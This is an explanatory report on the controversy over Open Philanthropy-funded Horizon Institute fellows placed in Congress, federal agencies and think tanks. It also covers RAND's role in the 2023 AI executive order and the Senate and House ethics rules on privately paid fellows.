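# The dispute over Open Philanthropy-funded AI fellows in Washington and trust between AI policy groups

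## The fellowship, its funder and the two camps in AI policy

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them get temporary policy jobs. The article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, started a dispute that has outlasted those fellowships. Critics charged that the money created conflicts of interest, shifted lawmakers' attention from harms AI was already causing to the possibility of human extinction, and would lead to rules that suited the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy and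 Horizon rejected the charges. Many people on both sides wanted Congress to regulate the same companies, so the dispute also raises the question of whether they could trust each other enough to work together.

### Why Congress borrows experts

A congressional fellow works on the staff of a lawmaker or a committee for a fixed term while an outside body pays the salary. The usual term is one year, according to IEEE-USA's *General Information*, a guide from an engineers' association that sponsors its own fellows. Fellows are not employees of Congress, but offices give them assignments and responsibility similar to a legislative assistant's. In its first call for applicants, in 2021, Open Philanthropy told prospective congressional fellows to expect to research policy questions, brief members and colleagues, draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. Critics care who pays for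 this work because some of it is very close to writing law.

Similar fellowships existed before Horizon's. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a large programme, and a smaller body, TechCongress, specialises in technologists. Offices compete for these fellows. According to the 2021 call, about 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and there were seven placement offers for every TechCongress fellow in 2020.

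Congress once had its own agency for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972, after members had complained for a decade that they had to take the executive branch's word on scientific matters. Over the next two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Some members thought its reports slow, costly or biased, but its opponents mainly argued that it duplicated work other bodies could do. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government. The office then had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*.

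Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law. The House voted $6 million to revive it in 2019, but the final spending act included no money for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over some of the office's work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It opened a dedicated science and technology unit in 2019 and planned to expand the unit from 49 analysts to 140.

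In a 2016 survey cited in Kornberg and Kinsella's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with that access rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys asked about policy expertise in general, so they give only a rough idea of how short Congress was of people who understood AI.

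Money is a large part of the difficulty. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* cites an earlier survey of 184 senior aides, which concluded that Congress lacks the resources to do its work properly. The obstacles are worse for technical staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation that recommends Horizon to donors, cites slow government hiring and pay far below what scientists and engineers earn in industry. It says that under 1 percent of new AI PhDs enter government. Those who do come to Capitol Hill often leave. TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* reports that 30 of the 123 fellows placed there so far became full-time congressional staff.

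Founders Pledge and Horizon both have an interest in describing the shortage as severe, but the critics Politico interviewed did not dispute it. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He also said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

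### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that advisers had often urged her to follow her passions. She thought that if every large donor did so, they would miss some of the best chances to help people.

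The foundation therefore compares causes before funding them. It asks how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much additional money would help. Its causes include malaria vaccines, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing reform. It has also funded work on AI since 2015, reasoning that competition rewards companies for advancing the technology while the risks fall on everyone else. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that by October 2023 the foundation had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

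Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said the change was part of a plan to serve more donors, and that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024 and more than twice that so far in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It now says it has directed over $5 billion since 2014, including more than $1 billion in 2025. The foundation was still called Open Philanthropy during the 2023 dispute.

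Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with the money or effort available. Its followers first concentrated on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Many later gave great weight to the long-term future of humanity, a view known as longtermism, and saw advanced AI as one of the main threats to it. The movement's reputation in Washington suffered badly in late 2022, when police arrested one of its biggest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, on fraud charges. Open Philanthropy shares much of the movement's reasoning and has funded its organisations, so some of the suspicion in 2023 came from that association.

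### How Horizon began and how it works

Zwetsloot had the idea for the fellowship while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). It was usually safer to hire a policy specialist and teach them the basics of AI, and there were few programmes he could send the technologists to. He had no nonprofit and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship on trial.

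The fellowship's first round was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship and had a deadline in September 2021. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, later told Politico that Horizon's founders ran it "as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. He said the foundation took no active part in screening, training or placing anyone. Zwetsloot also described the relationship as hands-off.

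The published documents are consistent with that account, but they show that the foundation was more involved in the programme than "hands-off" suggests. Open Philanthropy paid some of the first fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and had to agree to any renewal of a fellowship. The call for applicants sought people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated more directly that the purpose was to enlarge the community working where US policy overlaps with the foundation's longtermist work.

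The first 15 fellows had varied backgrounds. According to their Open Philanthropy biographies, they included an astrophysicist from the chipmaker Nvidia, a practising doctor and a lawyer who had worked on nuclear nonproliferation. One fellow had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, a group that campaigns on racial bias in data systems, and another had done doctoral research on algorithmic fairness.

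Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Its donors since then include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon has a policy of refusing money from anyone who appears to want the fellowship to produce particular policy outcomes. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate funding, according to a summary by fundsforNGOs.

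The fellowship has worked in much the same way since its first round. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) carries Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Applicants choose one of three tracks (Congress, the executive branch or think tanks), then complete written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They don't need previous policy experience. Those selected take a part-time remote course of about ten weeks on how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, which ends with a weekend in Washington.

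Matching then takes about two months. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and holds practice interviews. Each office decides whom to take, and most fellows receive several offers. During the placement, the host organisation supervises and directs the fellow's work, and Horizon pays the salary. Fellows can renew for a second term, for up to two years in total.

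Fellows' pay has risen since the early rounds. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists the rates for placements that began in 2023, and Horizon's current call lists those for 2027.

| Level | Typical experience, 2027 | First term | Base pay, 2023 | Base pay, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow (think tanks only) | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $70,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $105,000 | $130,000 |
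| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | No such level | $190,000 or more |

Fellows in the 2027 cohort also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving to Washington. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he did not want the salary to be an obstacle, or to be so high that it attracted people who would refuse a government wage afterwards.

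The programme has grown well beyond what Politico described. In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort. It reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. That measure is broader than TechCongress's count of people who stayed on the Hill, so the two figures do not show that Horizon is better at keeping experts in Congress.

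### Congress and the two camps in autumn 2023

Politico's article appeared just as Congress seemed ready to legislate on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had begun a series of AI Insight Forums, where senators met technology executives and researchers behind closed doors. His lieutenants on AI were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a framework for AI law that included requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced models. Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each had a Horizon fellow in their office.

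Two loose camps were trying to shape the outcome. One was the safety groups, organisations mainly concerned with catastrophe or extinction caused by advanced AI. In autumn 2023 some of them wanted limits on the development of the most powerful models, and some wanted tighter restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Some prominent people who shared their worries supported licensing. Several of the groups were only months old. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which began work in August, said it had already met two dozen lawmakers, and the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

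The Center for AI Safety had a grant from Open Philanthropy, but not every safety group did. Matsakis found that the founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation was funding it himself, and that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. But both founders had organised effective altruism student groups. The camp was closer to being a single network than to having a single funder, though outsiders could easily assume it was both.

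AI-ethics critics are researchers and civil society groups who care most about how AI systems already in use affect people. They wanted Congress to address biased decisions, misinformation, weakened privacy and threats to copyright. Two of the main critics in Politico's article were Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the September Insight Forum, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Both doubted the case for extinction risk and the urgency of that risk. Venkatasubramanian called it "speculative science fiction".

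The critics feared that Congress would address only one set of concerns, though a single law could in principle have covered both. They were also building a presence in Washington. In late September, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this alliance was badly outmatched, and told Politico that the effective altruists were "much more coordinated".

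## What the 2023 reporting found

Brendan Bordelon's Politico article of 13 October 2023 mainly reported where the fellows worked. Those with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young were working on AI or a closely related issue, and Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows had gone to the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Some were at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation, which advises the government, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Politico's figure of "more than a dozen" fellows covers all these places, not just Congress.

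Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" goes too far, because Open Philanthropy had published the names, hosts and biographies of the first 15 fellows in 2022. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, cited Horizon's own website for the detail about Blumenthal's fellow. This information was public, but people had to know that Horizon existed to look it up.

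### Where the fellows were and what they did

According to Open Philanthropy's records, only two of the 15 fellows in the first group went to Congress, one to Heinrich's office and one to the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. Three went to federal agencies and ten to think tanks. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity, including the fellow at the Pentagon, so the label "AI fellows" is slightly imprecise.

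Nobody on that list went to Rounds, Young or Blumenthal. Their fellows must have come with the 2023 cohort, which started work that summer, or moved from another host for a second placement. They had probably been in those offices for only a few months when Politico wrote about them. That was long enough to brief a senator or comment on a draft, but it makes these fellows less likely to have shaped positions their senators already held.

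Heinrich's fellow, an astrophysicist, supported the Senate AI Caucus and the office's work on technology and energy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that other fellows were studying how to audit AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. One had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, so they are not a fair sample. None of them involves the work that worried critics most, advising senators who were writing AI bills.

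The foundation's call for applicants listed drafting legislation among the duties. Zwetsloot answered that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and passes none on to fellows.

### The grants beyond the fellowship

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. The exact figure in the foundation's grant record is $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow. That is well above a fellow's salary because the total also included grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme.

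The fellowship was a small part of the foundation's spending on AI policy in Washington. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the think tank's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It also funded the Center for AI Safety.

RAND received about $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to a 2024 letter to the think tank from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The remaining $5.5 million or so came from a gift in April. RAND later received a further $2.5 million, which Matheny divided between a research fund and a technology policy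 training programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

For scale, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Lobbying is not directly comparable to think tank grants, because lobbyists seek particular decisions for a client, while a grant pays for researchers whose conclusions the donor may not control. But the comparison shows that Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI policy work even by the technology industry's standards.

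One foundation paid for both the fellows and some of the think tanks that hosted them, and several of the people running these organisations had been colleagues. Matheny founded CSET, served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then took over RAND. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny also sat on a Horizon board, which the newspaper describes as advisory.

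In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre that received Open Philanthropy money, offered an innocent explanation for why the same names kept appearing. Until recently, Nevo said, effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. This is a good explanation, but it does not answer the worry that officials who wanted advice on AI risk were drawing on a small group with one main donor.

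### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about two weeks after the article on the fellows. Section 4, on safety and security, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards for AI. It also required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

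In mid-December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the AI executive order. According to Cruz's letter, RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were most involved in Section 4. Alstott had worked with Matheny at the White House before both joined RAND, and Politico described both men as well-known effective altruists.

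At an internal RAND meeting in October, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected from the White House the next week. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. In a statement carried by DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND's job was to do research and share it with policymakers. RAND later told Fox News that its researchers had informed the order but that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting it.

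RAND and Politico agreed that RAND had supplied material before the order was issued. They disagreed about how much, and about whether that was normal. Think tanks routinely give governments ideas, and Nevo complained that Politico had used "a conspiratorial tone" about something RAND had done for decades. But an AI researcher told Politico that helping an administration carry out its own priorities differs from being the first to recommend key provisions. The researcher said, in remarks quoted by Liberty Nation, that in the second case RAND had become an "influence operation".

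The right description depends on whether the White House already wanted these provisions when RAND proposed them. Cruz argued in his letter that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The match is striking, but it doesn't show who had the ideas first. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials may already have settled much of the text, and a witness who was advising them could have been describing measures they had already chosen.

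At least one of the provisions, the protection of model weights, had an earlier source. Nevo pointed out that it was already among the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies earlier in 2023. He also said that neither he nor his centre had worked on the order or known about it, but he was speaking for one small part of RAND, and Alstott worked in a different part.

The dates of the grants also weaken the idea that Open Philanthropy paid for the drafting. The $10.5 million gift came in the same month as the order, too late to have funded much of the work on it, although the April gift could have. Neither gift shows that the foundation asked for any particular provision.

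Some later coverage overstated the evidence. DailyAI, for example, wrote that RAND's consulting had included drafting the final documents. According to Cruz's summary, Politico claimed that RAND had provided drafts to help the White House, which leaves open how much officials changed them. These accounts also do not name a Horizon fellow among the drafters. The article on RAND concerns a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded and provides little evidence about the fellows in Congress.

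### The effective altruists in Washington

Bordelon published two more articles around the end of the year. One reported that technology companies were also funding congressional fellows. The other moved beyond Open Philanthropy's grants to effective altruists in general, and described "a small army" of them dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. An unnamed biosecurity researcher called the funders linked to the movement "an epic infiltration".

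This is the hardest claim in the series to test. A reporter can count effective altruists in policy jobs, but to show that they dominated, the reporter would also need to know what other advisers had asked for and failed to get. Companies, civil rights groups and the armed forces were all trying to influence the same decisions.

Several people with Washington experience gave a more mixed picture in VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials there had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought they were being duped was wrong. Beall ran a company that sold AI testing and training to the government and said it had taken no philanthropic money. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, criticized effective altruism as not "particularly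 helpful" for policy, but said that RAND's mix of people and disciplines made it a bad place to push an ideology. Both men had reasons to defend their institutions, but neither belonged to the effective altruism movement.

### What the articles documented and what they inferred

The series contains claims of very different strength, and people who cited it later often ran them together. The table sorts the main ones.

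| Claim | Standing | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money paid for fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Documented | The foundation's grant records and Horizon's biographies |
| The foundation gave CSET and RAND more than $110 million between 2019 and 2023 | Documented | Grant records, Cruz's letter and the Washington Examiner |
| RAND contributed to the executive order | Documented, but its extent is in dispute | Politico, Matheny's remarks and RAND's spokespeople |
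| Fellows turned their offices towards long-term risk | Inferred | Who paid them and where they worked |
| RAND's advice reflected its donor's priorities | Inferred | Grants, shared backgrounds and similar policy ideas |
| Effective altruists dominated AI policy in Washington | Inferred | The number of people in policy jobs and the opinions of some observers |
| Open Philanthropy or Horizon told a fellow what to advise | Not shown | No document or named witness |
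| A fellow wrote or changed a provision of a bill | Not shown | No article identifies such a provision |

The inferences in the middle of the table are fairly reasonable. A foundation that cares about catastrophic risk is likely to fund people who share its concern, and those people will probably bring that concern to work without being told to. But the Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, which would also fit the facts. In that case, the money gives a view more prominence without changing anyone's mind. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the fellows advised and what their offices would have done without them, and the articles contain almost no information on either point.

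None of Politico's articles traced a provision of a bill to a fellow. A fellow could still have shaped a bill without leaving any public trace, because bills name their sponsors but not the staff who drafted them, and offices have little reason to tell a reporter who wrote which paragraph. But until someone traces specific text to a fellow, the charge that fellows wrote the law remains a suspicion.

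The closest thing to an example came two years later. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Senators later added the bill to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the GAIN AI Act.

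The remaining evidence is a coincidence of timing and subject. Many effective altruists and many national security conservatives favour controls on chip exports to China, and Banks could easily have reached that position without a fellow. Horizon's published profiles offer somewhat firmer evidence that fellows worked on the issue. According to one, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls". Another fellow had researched such controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both got offers to stay in government. Many in the movement wanted the policy they worked on, but the work was also the job their hosts had given them.

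The clearest link between a person and a policy involves Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed a project at CSET and was not a Horizon fellow. Government documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while in the White House, brought Buchanan in to help with AI policy. Semafor later named Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of Biden's limits on chip exports. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

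His case shows that someone from a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy could have real influence on a major policy, but not that the foundation directed that influence. As a senior White House adviser, he also had far more power than a fellow on a one-year placement.

### How the network grew

The four senators whose offices Politico named were evenly split between the parties. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. That count makes it hard to describe the fellowship as a route into only one party's offices, even though Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats.

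Fifteen is also a small share of the more than 80 fellows Horizon said it had placed by January 2026. Most seem to have gone elsewhere, as in the first cohort. Binghamton University lists hosts that include the Commerce Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The Heritage Foundation and the White House have also taken fellows.

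Horizon's budget grew with the programme. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. In 2023 it received $11.8 million, about four times the cost of the original fellowship, from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It is harder to tell how much of Horizon's later funding came from the couple. Tax filings collected by Grantable show that two of its larger grants in 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for other donors, and the filings don't show whose account a grant came from. Horizon says that its donors, like its fellows, span the ideological spectrum, but the public filings don't show whether this is true.

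Congress now treats the programme as an ordinary part of its fellowship system. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programmes run by geologists, veterans and specialists in ageing. According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), in October 2026 still no House member appeared to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was recruiting a fellow to do so. He said that in every other office, the person who handles AI has to handle other issues too. An externally funded fellow who works full-time on AI could therefore easily know more about it than anyone else in the office.

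## Conflict of interest and disclosure when outsiders pay government staff

Politico's first article quoted two government-ethics watchdogs with different complaints. Tim Stretton directed congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonpartisan group that investigates waste and corruption. He objected to the fellows' work. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that the public could not easily see whose money paid the fellows.

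A fellowship can create a conflict of interest even when its funding is disclosed. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, found two technology fellows in House offices whom the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation openly advertised as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

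### Stretton's argument

Stretton's case, as reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, has three steps:

1. Open Philanthropy has an interest in how Congress regulates AI.
2. Fellows whose salaries it funds are helping Congress decide how to regulate AI.
3. A congressional fellow should not work on an issue in which the fellow's funder has an interest.

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could improperly influence an official duty, whether or not it does. Stretton therefore did not have to show that Open Philanthropy gave anyone instructions or that any advice was slanted. The normal remedy is to keep the person away from that duty, so these fellows should not work on AI policy, however good their advice is.

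Whether these fellowships create a conflict of interest depends largely on whether "interest" includes policy goals or only financial gain. In Politico's paraphrase, Stretton first said that fellows should stay off issues where their funder has "specific policy interests", which would cover a foundation that wants a certain law. He then said they should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on topics where their backers "conceivably stand to gain", which sounds more like money. His best-known line, that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", does not describe Horizon well, because Open Philanthropy is a foundation and not an AI company. However, Politico inserted the word "industry" into the quotation, so Stretton may have meant something broader.

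Stretton had made the argument more carefully before the dispute began, in his House committee testimony, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. He addressed the objection that an office would have little reason to want an expert who cannot work on the subject they know. He answered that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to supply offices with free labour. He also treated the funder's motive as relevant, calling it harmful to fund fellows "with the intent of pushing a particular policy perspective".

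POGO had tried to follow its own advice. It paid congressional fellows in 2018 and 2019, published their stipends, and spoke to them only about employment matters. The fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO directly or indirectly, and some had to sell assets or step aside from particular work. Stretton said these restrictions caused no undue burden. But POGO campaigns on how the whole government is run, which overlaps with most of a congressional committee's work. Either its fellows could work on very little, or POGO interpreted "benefit" more narrowly for itself than Stretton interpreted "interest" for Open Philanthropy.

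### What the foundation, Horizon and the offices denied

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that the foundation had a financial interest and called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were after money. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic. Even if Levine was right about motives, he did not address the foundation's interest in policy. He could hardly have denied that interest, since in the same exchange he referred to "our concerns around catastrophic risks", which are why the foundation funds AI policy work.

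Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon denied that the funder's interest influenced the fellows. He said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices, and that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. If this is all true, improper influence is much less likely. These safeguards still do not satisfy Stretton's rule, which bars the work whenever the funder has an interest, whatever precautions intermediaries take.

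The congressional offices mostly defended their supervision. A spokesperson for Senator Heinrich said that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said much the same about its own. Senator Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the senator's plan for AI licensing. Only Senator Young's office played down its fellow's role in AI policy, saying the fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI. Politico also had photographs of the fellows from the Rounds and Heinrich offices inside the Senate's closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023. The claim that some fellows worked on AI policy is therefore well supported, although nobody has traced any bill text to one of them.

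Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and AAAS, also pay for technology fellows. This challenges Stretton's third step, because a rule strict enough to keep Horizon fellows off AI might also keep a scientific society's fellows off science, and Congress has accepted such fellows for fifty years. POGO, on Stretton's side, had been criticising those older programmes since 2016, so it could accept that many of them broke the rule too, though this would mean objecting to a long-accepted practice.

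### The August 2022 document

Zwetsloot's statement about screening seems at odds with a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. According to Politico, the foundation said in the document that it was open to applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's own fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

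The two statements are strictly compatible, since a person can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that other people exaggerate it. But someone who thinks the subject distracts from present harms would be unlikely to apply under that description, or to look like a strong candidate. The wording would have skewed the applicant pool even if no interviewer asked applicants about their beliefs. It also fits the longtermist purpose in the foundation's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum.

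A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. The newspaper found that some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. This evidence is thin, since the source was friendly to Horizon and essays by some fellows are little evidence of what the others think, but it counts against the idea that fellows had to pass a test of belief. The document mainly helps Stretton with the first step of his argument, because it is hard to argue that the funder had no policy interest in a programme when it recruited people who shared its interests.

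### What Senate and House rules require

Both the House and the Senate generally ban private money for official work. The House adopted its ban in 1977, after a commission concluded that no private corporation or other outsider should pay for the House's official business. The ban also covers donated labour. The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) sets out an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the participant and give no "undue advantage to special interest groups". The Senate has a similar exception, and the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational.

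The best public argument for the fellowships is that Congress is short of experts and needs the help. But the rules allow fellows paid by outsiders on nearly the opposite ground, that the fellow is there to learn.

The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003) limits what Senate fellows may work on. If a single company, individual or industry provides most of a fellow's funding, the fellow may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The limit also applies to foundation funding. In the manual's example, a visiting professor gets all or part of a fellowship's funding from a foundation. The foundation's interests then determine which work the professor must avoid, and may rule out some committees altogether. The committee adds that most organisations have "identifiable legislative interests", so it is plainly not referring only to financial interests.

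The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' current web guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, contains the limit for funders who provide most of the money. It also contains a broader limit with no threshold, under which participants in a fellowship programme funded by an outside entity may not work on issues related to that entity's interests.

A literal reading of these texts supports Stretton. Open Philanthropy paid for the first group of fellows and had an active programme on AI policy, so a Senate fellow from that group should have avoided at least the parts of AI policy the foundation cared about. Levine's point about money would not have changed that. But the same literal reading would keep a fellow from a geological society off mining bills, and the Senate lists the geologists' programme, like Horizon's, on its own fellowships page. In practice, the Senate seems to take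 "interest" to mean something narrower than a whole subject. The manual allows this narrower reading, because the committee decides case by case and advises offices to ask it before they accept a fellow. None of the offices Politico quoted mentioned having asked.

Under the House limit, members should not give a fellow duties that bring the sponsor "any direct or indirect benefit", apart from adding to the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a drug company keeps paying one of its scientists during a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept the scientist, but the scientist must not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Levine's reply is much stronger on this point, because a foundation that gets the AI law it wanted has succeeded but has not obviously benefited in the way a drug company would.

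The House Committee on Ethics tells fellows to follow the same rules as employees but concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people the House does not employ. The Senate closes part of this gap. Its Rule 41, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires anyone who works there full-time for more than 90 days in a year on outside pay to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

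### Whether the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers Congress

Politico gave a different legal basis for the fellowships, writing that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". The Washington Examiner later repeated the claim. The claim is right about federal agencies but apparently wrong about the offices of senators and representatives, based on the text of the Act.

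The Act lets a "Federal agency" borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits. *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* of the U.S. Code defines that term to cover executive agencies, the military departments, the courts and some legislative-branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not name members' offices or congressional committees.

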